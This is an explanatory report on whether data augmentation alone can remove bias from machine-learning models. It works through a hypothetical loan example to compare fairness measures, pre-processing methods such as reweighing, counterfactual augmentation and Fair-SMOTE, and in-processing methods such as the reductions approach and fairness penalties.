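# Can data augmentation alone remove bias from machine-learning models, and do fairness methods work better in combination?

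## What bias means here and where in a model's life it can be corrected

Machine-learning models learn rules from past examples and apply them to new cases. Banks use these models to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to pick out patients for extra care. In this report, a model is biased when it makes systematically worse errors for one group of people than for another, or gives one group fewer favourable decisions. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age, is called the protected attribute. Algorithmic fairness is the field that tries to measure and reduce these differences.

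Much of a model's bias starts in its training data, so an obvious remedy is to change the data. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic examples, such as a copy of each sentence about a doctor with "he" changed to "she". Can that remove bias by itself? Does combining it with corrections made during training, or when the model is already in use, produce fairer models without losing much accuracy? Both answers depend on how we measure bias, which a small example can illustrate.

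### A loan example

In an invented example, a bank's loan officers judged 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and the bank trained a model on their decisions. The model then judged the same applicants, with the following results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded as creditworthy | 360 | 120 |
| Approved among the creditworthy | 306 | 84 |
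| Approved among the rest | 36 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 57% | 28% |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 10% |

The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the model approves (306 of 360 in group A). The false positive rate is the share of uncreditworthy applicants it approves (36 of 240 in group A). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the officers' records (846 of 1,000, or 84.6%). It is 85% in group A and 84% in the other group, so a bank that checked only accuracy would see almost no problem.

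Demographic parity requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. The bank misses it by 29 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to match across groups. The bank misses this too, with a gap of 15 points in true positive rates and 5 points in false positive rates. The paper also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

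Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups differ in how often they repay. These are good objections if the recorded outcomes are right. Unlike equalized odds, demographic parity doesn't rely on those records, which is why it still has defenders in areas like hiring and credit, where it is hard to get a reliable record of who deserved the job or loan.

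Neither condition specifies how to close a gap. The bank could equalize its true positive rates by approving 18 more creditworthy applicants from B, or by turning away 54 creditworthy applicants from A. The second route, called levelling down, closes the gap without making anyone in B better off.

Sampling noise also affects the measured gap between groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the habit of computing one number per group and comparing it with a fixed limit, because the number becomes less reliable as groups shrink. Even with 120 creditworthy people in group B, the bank's 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way.

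### Why the two conditions conflict

Call the share of a group recorded as creditworthy its base rate: 60% in A, 30% in B. Suppose the bank achieves equalized odds, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f that hold in both groups. A group with base rate b then has an approval rate of

tb + f(1 − b) = f + (t − f)b.

The difference between A's approval rate and B's is (t − f) × 0.3. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so t must equal f. The model then approves good and bad risks equally often, which makes it useless. The difference can otherwise be zero only if the two groups have equal base rates. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) proves the general result for yes-or-no outcomes in the same way.

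In the bank's case, raising B to A's rates of 85% and 15% would mean approving 102 of B's creditworthy applicants and 42 of the others. That is 144 of B's 400 applicants, or 36%, still well below A's 57%.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that the conflict goes away if one drops the half of equalized odds that requires equal false positive rates. The remaining half, equal opportunity, can hold together with demographic parity. In this example, to reach an 85% true positive rate and a 57% approval rate in group B while leaving A alone, the bank has to approve 102 of B's creditworthy applicants and 126 of the rest. B's false positive rate then becomes 45%, three times A's, and overall accuracy falls to 76.6%. Whether a method makes a model fairer therefore depends on the measure, and two studies of one method can disagree simply because they chose different measures.

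### Four sources of bias

One source of bias is a lack of data about a group. If the bank's files held only a handful of applicants from group B, the model could learn little about them. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) cites facial recognition that fails for darker-skinned women as an example.

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes of one group. The bank's officers may have marked down people in B who would have repaid. Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing, even though nobody misjudged anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a health system that used the cost of care as its measure of medical need, although cost tracked need unequally across groups. Ordinary validation can't catch this because it tests only how well a model predicts the label, not whether the label was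 the right one.

Proxies are features that carry information about the protected attribute without naming it. A first name can reveal sex, and a browsing history can reveal much more. Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't work because the model can reconstruct it from the remaining features.

The model itself can add bias. To isolate this effect, Subramonian and colleagues first train a separate model for each group and measure the gap between the groups' test errors. They then train one model on everyone and measure the gap again. If the joint model's gap is larger, it has amplified the bias. In their analysis of ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), this can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. A better-chosen penalty or stopping training earlier can reduce the amplification, but a larger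 model doesn't always help. They checked the theory on synthetic data and on coloured images of handwritten digits, and they acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify bias by other mechanisms. The result is still a problem for augmentation, because balancing the groups doesn't remove this source of bias.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the size of the first three kinds of bias across eight pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute, using five tabular datasets and two of medical images. They corrupted the training data in controlled amounts and measured the gap in true positive rates on unaltered test data. On Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women started at 8 points. Dropping 80% of the women from the training data widened it to 9. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning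 women as low earners widened it to 21, the same as dropping every woman. In six of the eight pairings, removing the disadvantaged group completely did not widen the gap by a statistically significant amount.

How much harm the bad labels did depended on how strongly the other features acted as proxies for the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from those features. Where it predicted almost perfectly, as on Adult and on a set of chest X-rays, flipping labels produced wide gaps between groups. In the two datasets where it predicted worst, flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group produced no significant gap. This is probably because a model that can't distinguish the groups can't learn a harsher standard for one of them, so the bad labels lower its predictions for both.

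With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairings. Most of those differences are within the spread between repeated runs, so this is only a hint. But it points to a weakness of adding data, because more applicants from group B won't help much if the same officers judged them. A limitation of all these results is that the test sets were "unbiased" only in being random samples of the original data, so they still contain whatever label bias that data had.

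### Three places to intervene

Researchers usually sort the remedies by when they act, and the sorting matters in practice because each stage demands different access.

Pre-processing methods, which include augmentation, resampling and reweighing, change the training data before training begins. To use them, the bank would need the officers' files, normally with each applicant's group, and would have to train the model again from scratch. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair* that a firm that buys a credit model trained on private files can't use these methods, and that whoever supplies a cleaned dataset can't guarantee the fairness of models that others train on it.

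In-processing changes the training objective or procedure, for example by adding a penalty for unequal treatment. It requires control of the training run, so the bank would need its own engineers or a cooperative vendor. Many of these methods use group membership during training but do not need it afterwards.

Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. For example, the bank might approve applicants from group B at a somewhat lower score. Setting the thresholds requires a labelled sample. After that, as Hardt and colleagues stress, the method needs only each new applicant's score and group. This requires very little technical access, but the bank has to ask every applicant for their race or sex, which Defrance and colleagues consider often infeasible.

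Researchers have studied some stages of correction more than others. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 341 studies, which found 212 on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing. The counts total more than 341, presumably because some studies work at more than one stage.

This scheme grew up around models that output a score. A language model outputs text, which has no threshold to move, and developers have found other ways to correct it without retraining:

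- Steering shifts the model's internal activations as it runs. *GGSS* (2026) does this for models that handle images and text, and concedes that the biased knowledge stays in the parameters.
- Decoding methods change how the model picks its next word. In the scheme that Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, describes, a second model judges each candidate word for fairness and fluency and can send it back with a critique. It works through an ordinary text interface, with no access to the weights.
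- Prompting, the approach of *DeFrame* (2026), puts carefully designed instructions in the input.

All of these are inference-time methods, which apply corrections when a trained model is used. Post-processing is one of them. The access they need ranges from full access to the model's internals for steering to almost none for prompting.

The literature labels these stages inconsistently. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a widely used survey, has a fourth category, "intra-processing", for changes to a trained model's weights or decoding without further training, and it classes prompts as pre-processing because they alter the model's input. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the term, used it for methods that include fine-tuning, which is a form of training. It is more useful to divide methods by whether they require retraining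 the model. Pre-processing and in-processing methods do, and inference-time methods don't.

### The accuracy-fairness frontier

Suppose the bank knew, for each applicant, the exact probability of a "creditworthy" record given everything in the file. To maximise accuracy, it would approve everyone above one half. That rule will usually give the groups different approval rates, and to bring the rates closer the bank has to reverse some of its decisions, which lowers expected accuracy. Reversing decisions near one half lowers it least. Approving somebody at 0.45 lowers the chance of a correct decision only from 0.55 to 0.45, while approving somebody at 0.10 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.10. If the bank starts with the cases near one half, the first steps toward equal approval rates reduce accuracy only slightly, and later steps reduce it more.

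The resulting curve, called the accuracy-fairness frontier, shows the highest accuracy reachable at each permitted level of disparity. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the decision rule that reaches it. For demographic parity, the best policy raises the favoured group's threshold from 1/2 to 1/2 + λ/(2π) and lowers the other group's to 1/2 − λ/(2π), where π is each group's share of the population and λ grows as the permitted disparity shrinks. With λ at 0.1, the bank's thresholds would be 0.58 for A and 0.375 for B. B's threshold moves further because B is smaller, so each changed decision shifts its approval rate more.

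Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that the position of the frontier depends on the population, what the decision-maker values and the fairness measure, not on whether the developer worked on the data, the training or the outputs. Their proof covers every possible decision rule on a given set of features, including a pipeline that chains three methods together, so combining methods can't move a model past the frontier. It might bring the model closer, because real models learn from limited data and generally fall short of the frontier. That leaves room for a method to improve fairness without reducing accuracy, or even to improve both.

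All of this assumes the labels are correct. Suppose, in the bank example, that 40 of the people in B whom the officers marked as bad risks, and whom the model rejects, would have repaid, and that every other record is right. A second model makes the same decisions except that it approves those 40. Measured against the officers' records, the original model's accuracy is 84.6% and the second model's is 80.6%. Measured against what would really have happened, the two figures swap. The fairness measures are also misleading. On the records, the second model's false positive rate in B appears to be 24%, compared with 10% for the original. The original model's true positive rate in B appears to be 70% but is really 52.5%, because 160 people deserved approval and it approved 84 of them.

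Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that an "ideal" distribution of data always exists on which the best accuracy and the best fairness coincide, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the biased dataset. The theorem doesn't show whether the bank's own applicants, correctly labelled, would match that distribution.

Direct evidence is scarce because it requires a dataset with two sets of labels. Defrance and colleagues used one that covers 856 school pupils and includes both human guesses about how each pupil would do and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. When they tested the models against the guesses, accuracy fell as fairness rose, which is the usual finding. When they tested against the actual results, accuracy and fairness rose together, and the methods with the better trade-off on the guesses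 did worse. This is a single small dataset, and the actual results are probably somewhat biased too. Still, the ranking of methods changed with the labels, and most comparisons have only one set. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that researchers who write about fairness methods commonly admit that their labels might be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

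## How data augmentation and other corrections to training data work

The simplest correction, reweighing, leaves the loan officers' records as they are and changes how much each one counts. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes it alongside related methods that copy, drop or relabel records.

### Reweighing and resampling

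If group and label were statistically independent, the share of records in any combination of the two would be the group's share times the label's share. Reweighing divides that expected share by the actual one:

weight = P(group) P(label) / P(group, label).

In the loan example, 60% of the applicants belong to group A and 48% of all applicants have a "creditworthy" record. If group and creditworthiness were independent, 0.6 × 0.48 = 28.8% of the records would be creditworthy records from group A. The actual figure is 36%, so each of these records gets a weight of 28.8/36 = 0.8.

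| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, creditworthy | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |
| A, not creditworthy | 240 | 1.3 | 312 |
| B, creditworthy | 120 | 1.6 | 192 |
| B, not creditworthy | 280 | 0.743 | 208 |

The weighted share of creditworthy applicants is now 48% in both groups. During training, the learning algorithm multiplies each record's error by its weight, so a mistake about a creditworthy applicant counts twice as much in B as in A. AIF360, IBM's open-source toolkit of fairness methods, includes a reweighing function.

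Suppose the bank instead duplicates a random half of group B's 400 records, bringing the group to 600. About 180 of the 600 will be creditworthy, which is still 30%. The groups are now the same size, but group and label are as closely linked as before. People call both operations "balancing the data", but equalizing group sizes can only help with a lack of data about B, while equalizing label rates is meant to address label bias.

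For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders copy and drop whole records until each combination reaches its weighted total. The bank would add 72 creditworthy applicants from B and 72 uncreditworthy ones from A, and remove 72 from each of the other two combinations. Uniform sampling picks these records at random. Preferential sampling first trains a model to rank applicants by their probability of being creditworthy, then copies and drops the ones closest to the borderline. The reasoning is that prejudice probably affected close calls most.

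A more drastic method, massaging, changes the labels themselves. The number of pairs to relabel is the gap in label rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total number of applicants. Here that is 0.3 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 72. The bank would switch the labels of the 72 highest-ranked applicants from B whom the officers had marked as not creditworthy, and of the 72 lowest-ranked applicants from A whom they had marked as creditworthy.

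All of these methods treat the entire 30-point gap in the records as something the model shouldn't learn. If part of the gap reflects a real difference in repayment, they overcorrect. Apart from massaging, they also leave individual errors in place. Reweighing, for example, corrects the group's average but doesn't identify the people the officers misjudged. Someone in B who would have repaid, but whom the officers marked as a bad risk, keeps that label in the reweighed data, with a weight of 0.743.

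Kamiran and Calders acknowledge two further assumptions. They keep the overall share of favourable labels fixed, which suits a bank with a limited amount to lend. They also measure accuracy against the recorded labels, even where those may be biased. They justify this by arguing that any guess about which labels are wrong would favour methods built on the same guess.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

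Changing one or two words can often turn a sentence about a man into a sentence about a woman. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) defined counterfactual data augmentation as adding, for every training example x with label y, a second example c(x) with the same label, where c changes only the protected attribute.

Data augmentation has been used in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", "he" refers to the doctor. Augmentation adds a copy of the sentence with "she" in place of "he", and the pronoun still refers to the doctor. A model trained on both versions is less likely to associate doctors with men. The method addresses a specific gap in the training text, which may mention many women and many doctors but few women who are doctors.

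The basic tool is a dictionary of word pairs such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. But a dictionary with one entry for "her" makes a mistake in "Her teacher was proud of her", where the first "her" is possessive and should become "his", while the second is an object and should become "him". Lu and colleagues use part-of-speech tags to tell the two apart.

Lu and colleagues don't swap a gendered word that refers to a named person, since otherwise the text would call Queen Elizabeth a king. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen gender associations. If a text introduces Tom and then says "He is a successful and powerful executive", the copy is identical to the original. The training data then contain the sentence twice, which strengthens the association between "he" and "executive".

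Hall Maudslay and colleagues addressed this by swapping first names as well. They paired names that were similar both in frequency and in how strongly they indicate one sex, using the 2,500 most frequent names of each sex in US Social Security records. Matching only by frequency might pair John with Taylor, a name that both sexes use, so some male Taylors would become Johns and still be male. Matching only by how strongly a name indicates one sex might pair James with Sybil. Sybil is so rare that most of its appearances in the new text would be in sentences originally about men, so the name would become a new marker of male contexts. A separate program has to work out whether "Rose" or "Mark" is a name or an ordinary word.

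They also proposed counterfactual data substitution, which replaces text instead of duplicating it. Each document has a 50% chance of being swapped, so the corpus stays the same size. Duplication produces odd statistics, such as almost every word occurring an even number of times. It is unclear whether this does any harm, and Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that the benefit of substitution was assumed, not demonstrated.

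In many languages, changing one word makes others wrong. The Spanish for "the German engineer is very skilled" is *el ingeniero alemán es muy experto* if the engineer is a man and *la ingeniera alemana es muy experta* if she is a woman. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handle this in four steps:

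1. Parse the sentence and reduce each word to its dictionary form.
2. Change the gender of one noun, here *ingeniero*.
3. Use a probability model of grammatical agreement to infer which other words must change with it.
4. Put each of those words into its new form.

About 90% of the resulting word forms were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures overstate the model's performance because most words in a sentence don't need to change. Of the words that did, the model changed about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, compared with 51% and 40% for simple hand-written rules. It does poorly on sentences like "he is an engineer and a writer" because two nouns joined by "and" needn't have the same gender, and the model cannot detect that both refer to one person.

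### Counterfactuals written by language models

Word lists also fail in English. Tokpo and Calders used a widely used dictionary to swap gendered words in a biography of a woman named Memory, and her bachelor's and master's degrees in accountancy became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, the name Laura became Anthony, but "teaching herself some Python" stayed the same because "herself" wasn't on the list.

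Tokpo and Calders correct these faulty copies and use them to train a model that writes better ones. One language model blanks out words that look unlikely in context, and a second fills in the blanks. A classifier then discards any text that still reads as though it were about someone of the original gender. A third model learns from the remaining pairs of original and corrected texts to write counterfactuals directly, with a penalty whenever its output doesn't switch gender.

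The new method improved fluency more on online comments than on biographies. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. On online comments, the new method scored 93, compared with 110 for the dictionary with name-swapping. On biographies, the two were practically tied, at 59.7 and 59.8. The new method may still be useful for words that nobody thought to put on a list.

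*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) collected 98,000 human-written rewrites of texts with demographic details changed, trained a model to make similar rewrites, and used it to alter the training data for a new language model, FairBERTa. The human-written examples avoid the errors of dictionary-based word swaps, but they are expensive to collect, and each new language would need its own set.

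In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) worry that swapping words alone produces text unlike a model's original training data, and that fine-tuning on such text makes the model worse at language in general. They therefore swap the gendered words and then use a larger off-the-shelf model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase the result with more context. For each text, they measure the uncertainty of the smaller model they want to correct by sampling several rephrasings, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating how widely the probability is spread over the different meanings. They drop the most uncertain texts, for example the top 30%, and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

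This produces more natural text but weakens the method's logic. A counterfactual is informative because it differs from the original only in the protected attribute. If the larger model adds a different setting when the subject is a woman, the pair differs in more than gender, and the added setting might itself reflect a stereotype.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

Counterfactual augmentation assumes that the label is still correct after the swap. That assumption is safe when the label is a pronoun's referent, but less safe when it is a diagnosis in a medical record, because the correct diagnosis can depend on the patient's sex.

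The swap also has to change everything that reveals the protected attribute. In the loan example, if the bank copies every record, exchanges A and B in the copy and keeps the label, each group has 1,000 records, 480 of them creditworthy. Both label rates are then 48%, just as with reweighing. But every other column, including any proxies, is the same in the original and the copy. The group column therefore no longer helps the model predict the label, and the swap has much the same effect as deleting that column.

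Kamiran and Calders tested the effect of deleting the sex column with a decision tree, a model that classifies people through a series of questions. On the Adult income data, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deletion cut the gap from 35 points to 18. The effect of a swap on such data therefore depends on how well the remaining columns serve as proxies for the one that changed. Swapping names in text is meant to deal with the most obvious proxy, but writing about men and women differs in many subtler ways.

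Some kinds of data, such as speech, barely allow swaps. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that a recording carries the words and the speaker's identity, accent and emotion in the same sound wave. There is no equivalent of replacing one word in a text, and crude attempts to remove the speaker's characteristics often damage the speech itself.

### Interpolating between examples

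In tables of numbers, augmentation can create new examples that lie between existing ones. The standard technique is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique). It takes a record with the rarer label, finds a similar record with that label, and creates a new one at a random point on the line between them. For example, SMOTE might use one applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $4,000 and another with an income of $40,000 and debts of $8,000 to create a third with an income of $35,000 and debts of $6,000.

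SMOTE, which was designed to balance labels, can make bias worse. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) reports that 24% of the people in the Adult dataset are high earners, and that men make up 86% of the high earners and 60% of the low earners. These figures imply that about 31% of the men and 10% of the women are high earners. If SMOTE adds high earners until there are as many as low earners, and 86% of the new ones are also men, the rates rise to 59% and 26%, and the gap grows from 21 points to 33. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the same increase in the predictions of a simple model trained on such data.

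Their alternative, Fair-SMOTE, divides the data by both group and label and enlarges every combination to the size of the largest. In the bank's data, the largest combination is the 360 creditworthy applicants in A. Fair-SMOTE would therefore create 120 uncreditworthy applicants for A, and 240 creditworthy and 80 uncreditworthy applicants for B. Each group would then have 720 records, half of them creditworthy.

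To create a record, Fair-SMOTE picks a random parent and its two nearest neighbours within the same combination. It usually shifts each of the parent's numerical values by a set proportion of the difference between the neighbours' values, and it randomly copies categories such as occupation from one of the three records. Chakraborty and colleagues say that this preserves the associations between columns, but the procedure chooses separately for each column, so it could give a new applicant one person's occupation and another's education.

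Fair-SMOTE then tries to remove biased labels. It trains a model on the enlarged data, flips each person's protected attribute, and deletes the record if the prediction changes. In the original datasets, between 3% and 19% of records failed this test. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the failures as biased labels, but the test doesn't check the label itself. It would flag a correctly labelled person near the model's threshold, and it would miss a wrongly rejected person if the model can predict the rejection from a proxy for the protected attribute.

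The method in *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton, 2023) enlarges only one combination of group and label. When the favoured group is the majority, as at the bank, it adds synthetic people with favourable labels to the other group. To raise B's rate from 30% to A's 60%, the bank would have to create 300 synthetic creditworthy applicants from 120 real ones. Interpolation assumes that people whose features fall between those of two creditworthy applicants are creditworthy too. It can't supply information about kinds of applicants who are missing from the records, and the 120 real applicants are the people in B whom the officers already approved of.

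### Fair Mixup

Interpolation can also combine examples from different groups. Mixup, a general technique for improving accuracy, blends two random examples in proportions t and 1 − t. In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) apply it to pairs with one member from each group, so the blends move gradually from one group to the other as t goes from 0 to 1. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) observes that these synthetic people belong to neither group.

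Chuang and Mroueh wanted to solve a problem with ordinary fairness penalties, which is that a model can have equal average scores for both groups on the training data and unequal ones on new data. Let μ(t) be the model's average score for blends at position t. The demographic parity gap is |μ(0) − μ(1)|, which depends only on the two ends. Fair Mixup penalises all the movement along the way:

R = ∫₀¹ |μ′(t)| dt.

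Suppose the average score is 0.40 for both groups but rises to 0.55 halfway between them. The gap is zero, but R is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The model's score responds to the difference between the groups, but the rise and fall cancel out. R can never be smaller than the gap, so reducing R to zero also closes the gap. For equalized odds, the method blends only people with the same label.

Fair Mixup trains a model to minimise the usual error on real examples plus λR, where λ sets the weight of the fairness term R. The blended examples appear only in R, so the method is partly in-processing, although it is described as augmentation. *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness* (2023) instead adds its blended examples to the dataset, so any model can train on them.

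Fair Mixup mainly targets bias that the model adds by relying on differences between the groups. It assumes that a blend of two examples is also a meaningful example, which is true of incomes but not of photographs, because averaging two photographs produces a double exposure. For images and text, Chuang and Mroueh's method can therefore blend the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs.

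### Generated records and images

A generative model can produce new examples without starting from a particular pair. Methods that use such a model differ mainly in how they stop it from reproducing the bias in its training data.

Zhou and colleagues describe several methods that use generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. FairGAN is trained to match the real data while removing any correlation with the protected attribute, though this may greatly reduce accuracy. Another approach starts with a causal diagram. If the bank believed that group membership influenced the officers both directly and through income, it could delete the direct arrow and generate each applicant's features in causal order, ending with the label. This addresses label bias more precisely than reweighing because it can keep the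 part of the gap that runs through income. But somebody has to draw the diagram and decide which arrows are unfair, and neither can be determined from the data alone.

Diffusion models create images by removing noise in small steps. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) mentions a method that switches the protected attribute during this process. A developer could use something similar to add faces from a group that is rare in a recognition system's training data. This assumes that the generator can depict people from that group accurately. If it was trained on equally skewed data, its pictures of them may be less varied or less accurate, and generating more pictures won't fix that.

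Other pre-processing methods change the existing data without adding examples. Feature repair edits columns so that they contain less information about the protected attribute, for instance by shifting both groups' incomes towards a common distribution. Learned fair representations replace the columns with a new set of numbers that obscures the attribute but keeps other useful information. Both methods target proxies for the attribute, which augmentation often leaves unchanged. Sohn and colleagues argue that making all the features independent of the attribute removes more information than necessary, since only the model's predictions need to be fair. Their method alters the data for a particular prediction task.

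### The case for correcting the data

Chakraborty and colleagues make the most direct argument for correcting the data. They say that bias comes from earlier decisions about what data to collect and how to label it, so those are what need correcting. Zhou and colleagues add that synthetic records can let an organisation avoid collecting more personal information about a group it has little data on.

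Pre-processing also has practical advantages. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, point out that it works with any kind of model and needs access only to the training data. With the methods of Kamiran and Calders, a bank uses group membership to prepare the data but doesn't need it to judge a new applicant. Kamiran and Calders consider this important because a bank that visibly applied different rules to different groups might have to defend this in court.

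Sohn and colleagues consider organisations that release data for others to use. A hospital network, for example, might share patient records with dozens of companies without knowing what models they will build. If the network corrects the records first, the companies could benefit without using a fairness method, or even knowing that one was needed. Earlier methods for correcting data did not guarantee that the benefit would carry over to those models, and Sohn and colleagues derive conditions under which it does.

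Waller and colleagues mainly object that these methods are intrusive because they change the dataset. Massaging is the clearest case, since it overwrites what the officers recorded. Reweighing is less intrusive and easy to undo.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that correcting the data frees developers from having to choose one definition of fairness. This is doubtful, because Reweighing and Fair-SMOTE give both groups the same label rate, which amounts to imposing demographic parity on the training labels. Equal base rates remove the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, but only within the corrected data. If base rates still differ among the bank's future applicants, the bank will still have to choose between the two conditions.

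## How fairness is enforced during training and at inference

With in-processing, the bank has to choose a condition before training starts, because the condition becomes part of what the training algorithm optimises. Suppose it chooses demographic parity and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. It then needs the model h that solves

minimise error(h), subject to |approval rate in A − approval rate in B| ≤ 0.05.

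Ordinary training algorithms minimise a single number, the loss, and can't handle a separate fairness constraint. In-processing methods therefore build the constraint into the loss.

### Putting a price on the gap

The standard mathematical tool is the Lagrangian, which adds a charge for exceeding the limit:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ(gap(h) − 0.05).

The multiplier λ, which can't be negative, sets how much a gap adds to L. (The full version has a second multiplier for gaps in B's favour.) When λ is small, the model with the lowest L may be an accurate one with a wide gap. As λ increases, wide gaps add too much to L for such a model to have the lowest value.

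Nobody knows the right price in advance. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find it with a game between two algorithms:

1. The learner trains the model with the lowest L at the current prices.
2. The other player measures that model's gaps. It raises the price of any limit that the model exceeds and lowers the price of any limit that the model meets with room to spare.
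3. The two repeat these steps until neither could improve its result by more than a small tolerance.

The learner's step is ordinary training with altered penalties. Normally the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. To enforce demographic parity, the game adds a fixed amount to the penalty for every approval in one group and subtracts a fixed amount for every approval in the other. The two amounts cancel out when weighted by group size, so at the bank, adding 0.17 in A means subtracting 0.25 in B.

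| | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, creditworthy | 0.17 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A, not creditworthy | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 |
| B, creditworthy | −0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B, not creditworthy | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last column gives the weight of a mistake about each kind of applicant, and any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train on these weights. A model given each applicant's group and exact probability of being creditworthy would then approve people above 0.58 in A and above 0.375 in B, the same thresholds that the optimal rule for demographic parity gave earlier.

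The column also resembles the weights from reweighing (0.8, 1.3, 1.6 and 0.743). But reweighing calculates its weights once, from the records, without checking the trained model's decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' procedure measures those decisions after every round and adjusts the costs until the decisions meet the limit.

Training produces one model per round, and the bank picks one at random for each decision. Randomising helps because a tiny change in the penalty for unfairness can switch the learner from a model that exceeds the limit to a much less accurate one that easily meets it. A mixture of the two can reach the limit without exceeding it. A bank that doesn't want to randomise can instead train one model for each penalty setting on a grid and choose the best. With two groups, the grid covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it covers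 three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

The procedure uses group membership to set the costs, but the finished model doesn't need it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this model has nearly the lowest possible error within the limit. The limit holds only approximately on new applicants, but for most kinds of model the possible violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples. For equalized odds, the relevant number is the number of examples in each combination of group and label, so the guarantee is loosest for small combinations, such as the bank's 120 creditworthy applicants in B.

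The original version handles only yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving an applicant, rejecting them or referring them to a loan officer. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a method called OptFair, whose learner can be a neural network.

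### Penalty terms

A simpler approach is to fix λ and train once, minimising

prediction error + λ × unfairness.

Fair Mixup adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times R, its measure of unfairness. With a penalty, the bank chooses λ and learns the resulting gap only after training, so it usually has to train many models with different values of λ to reach a particular gap. With a constraint, the bank instead sets the gap it will accept, and the algorithm finds the corresponding weight on unfairness.

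Approval rates are also hard to train on directly, because neural networks learn through small adjustments, and a small change in an applicant's score doesn't change the approval rate unless the score crosses the threshold. Penalties therefore usually compare scores instead of decisions, but equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose three applicants in group A score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and three in group B score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 approves two people in A and one in B.

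One remedy, MinDiff, compares the groups' whole score distributions and penalises a statistical distance between them. This would catch the difference in the example above. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) calls MinDiff the standard method for equal opportunity in Google's TensorFlow software.

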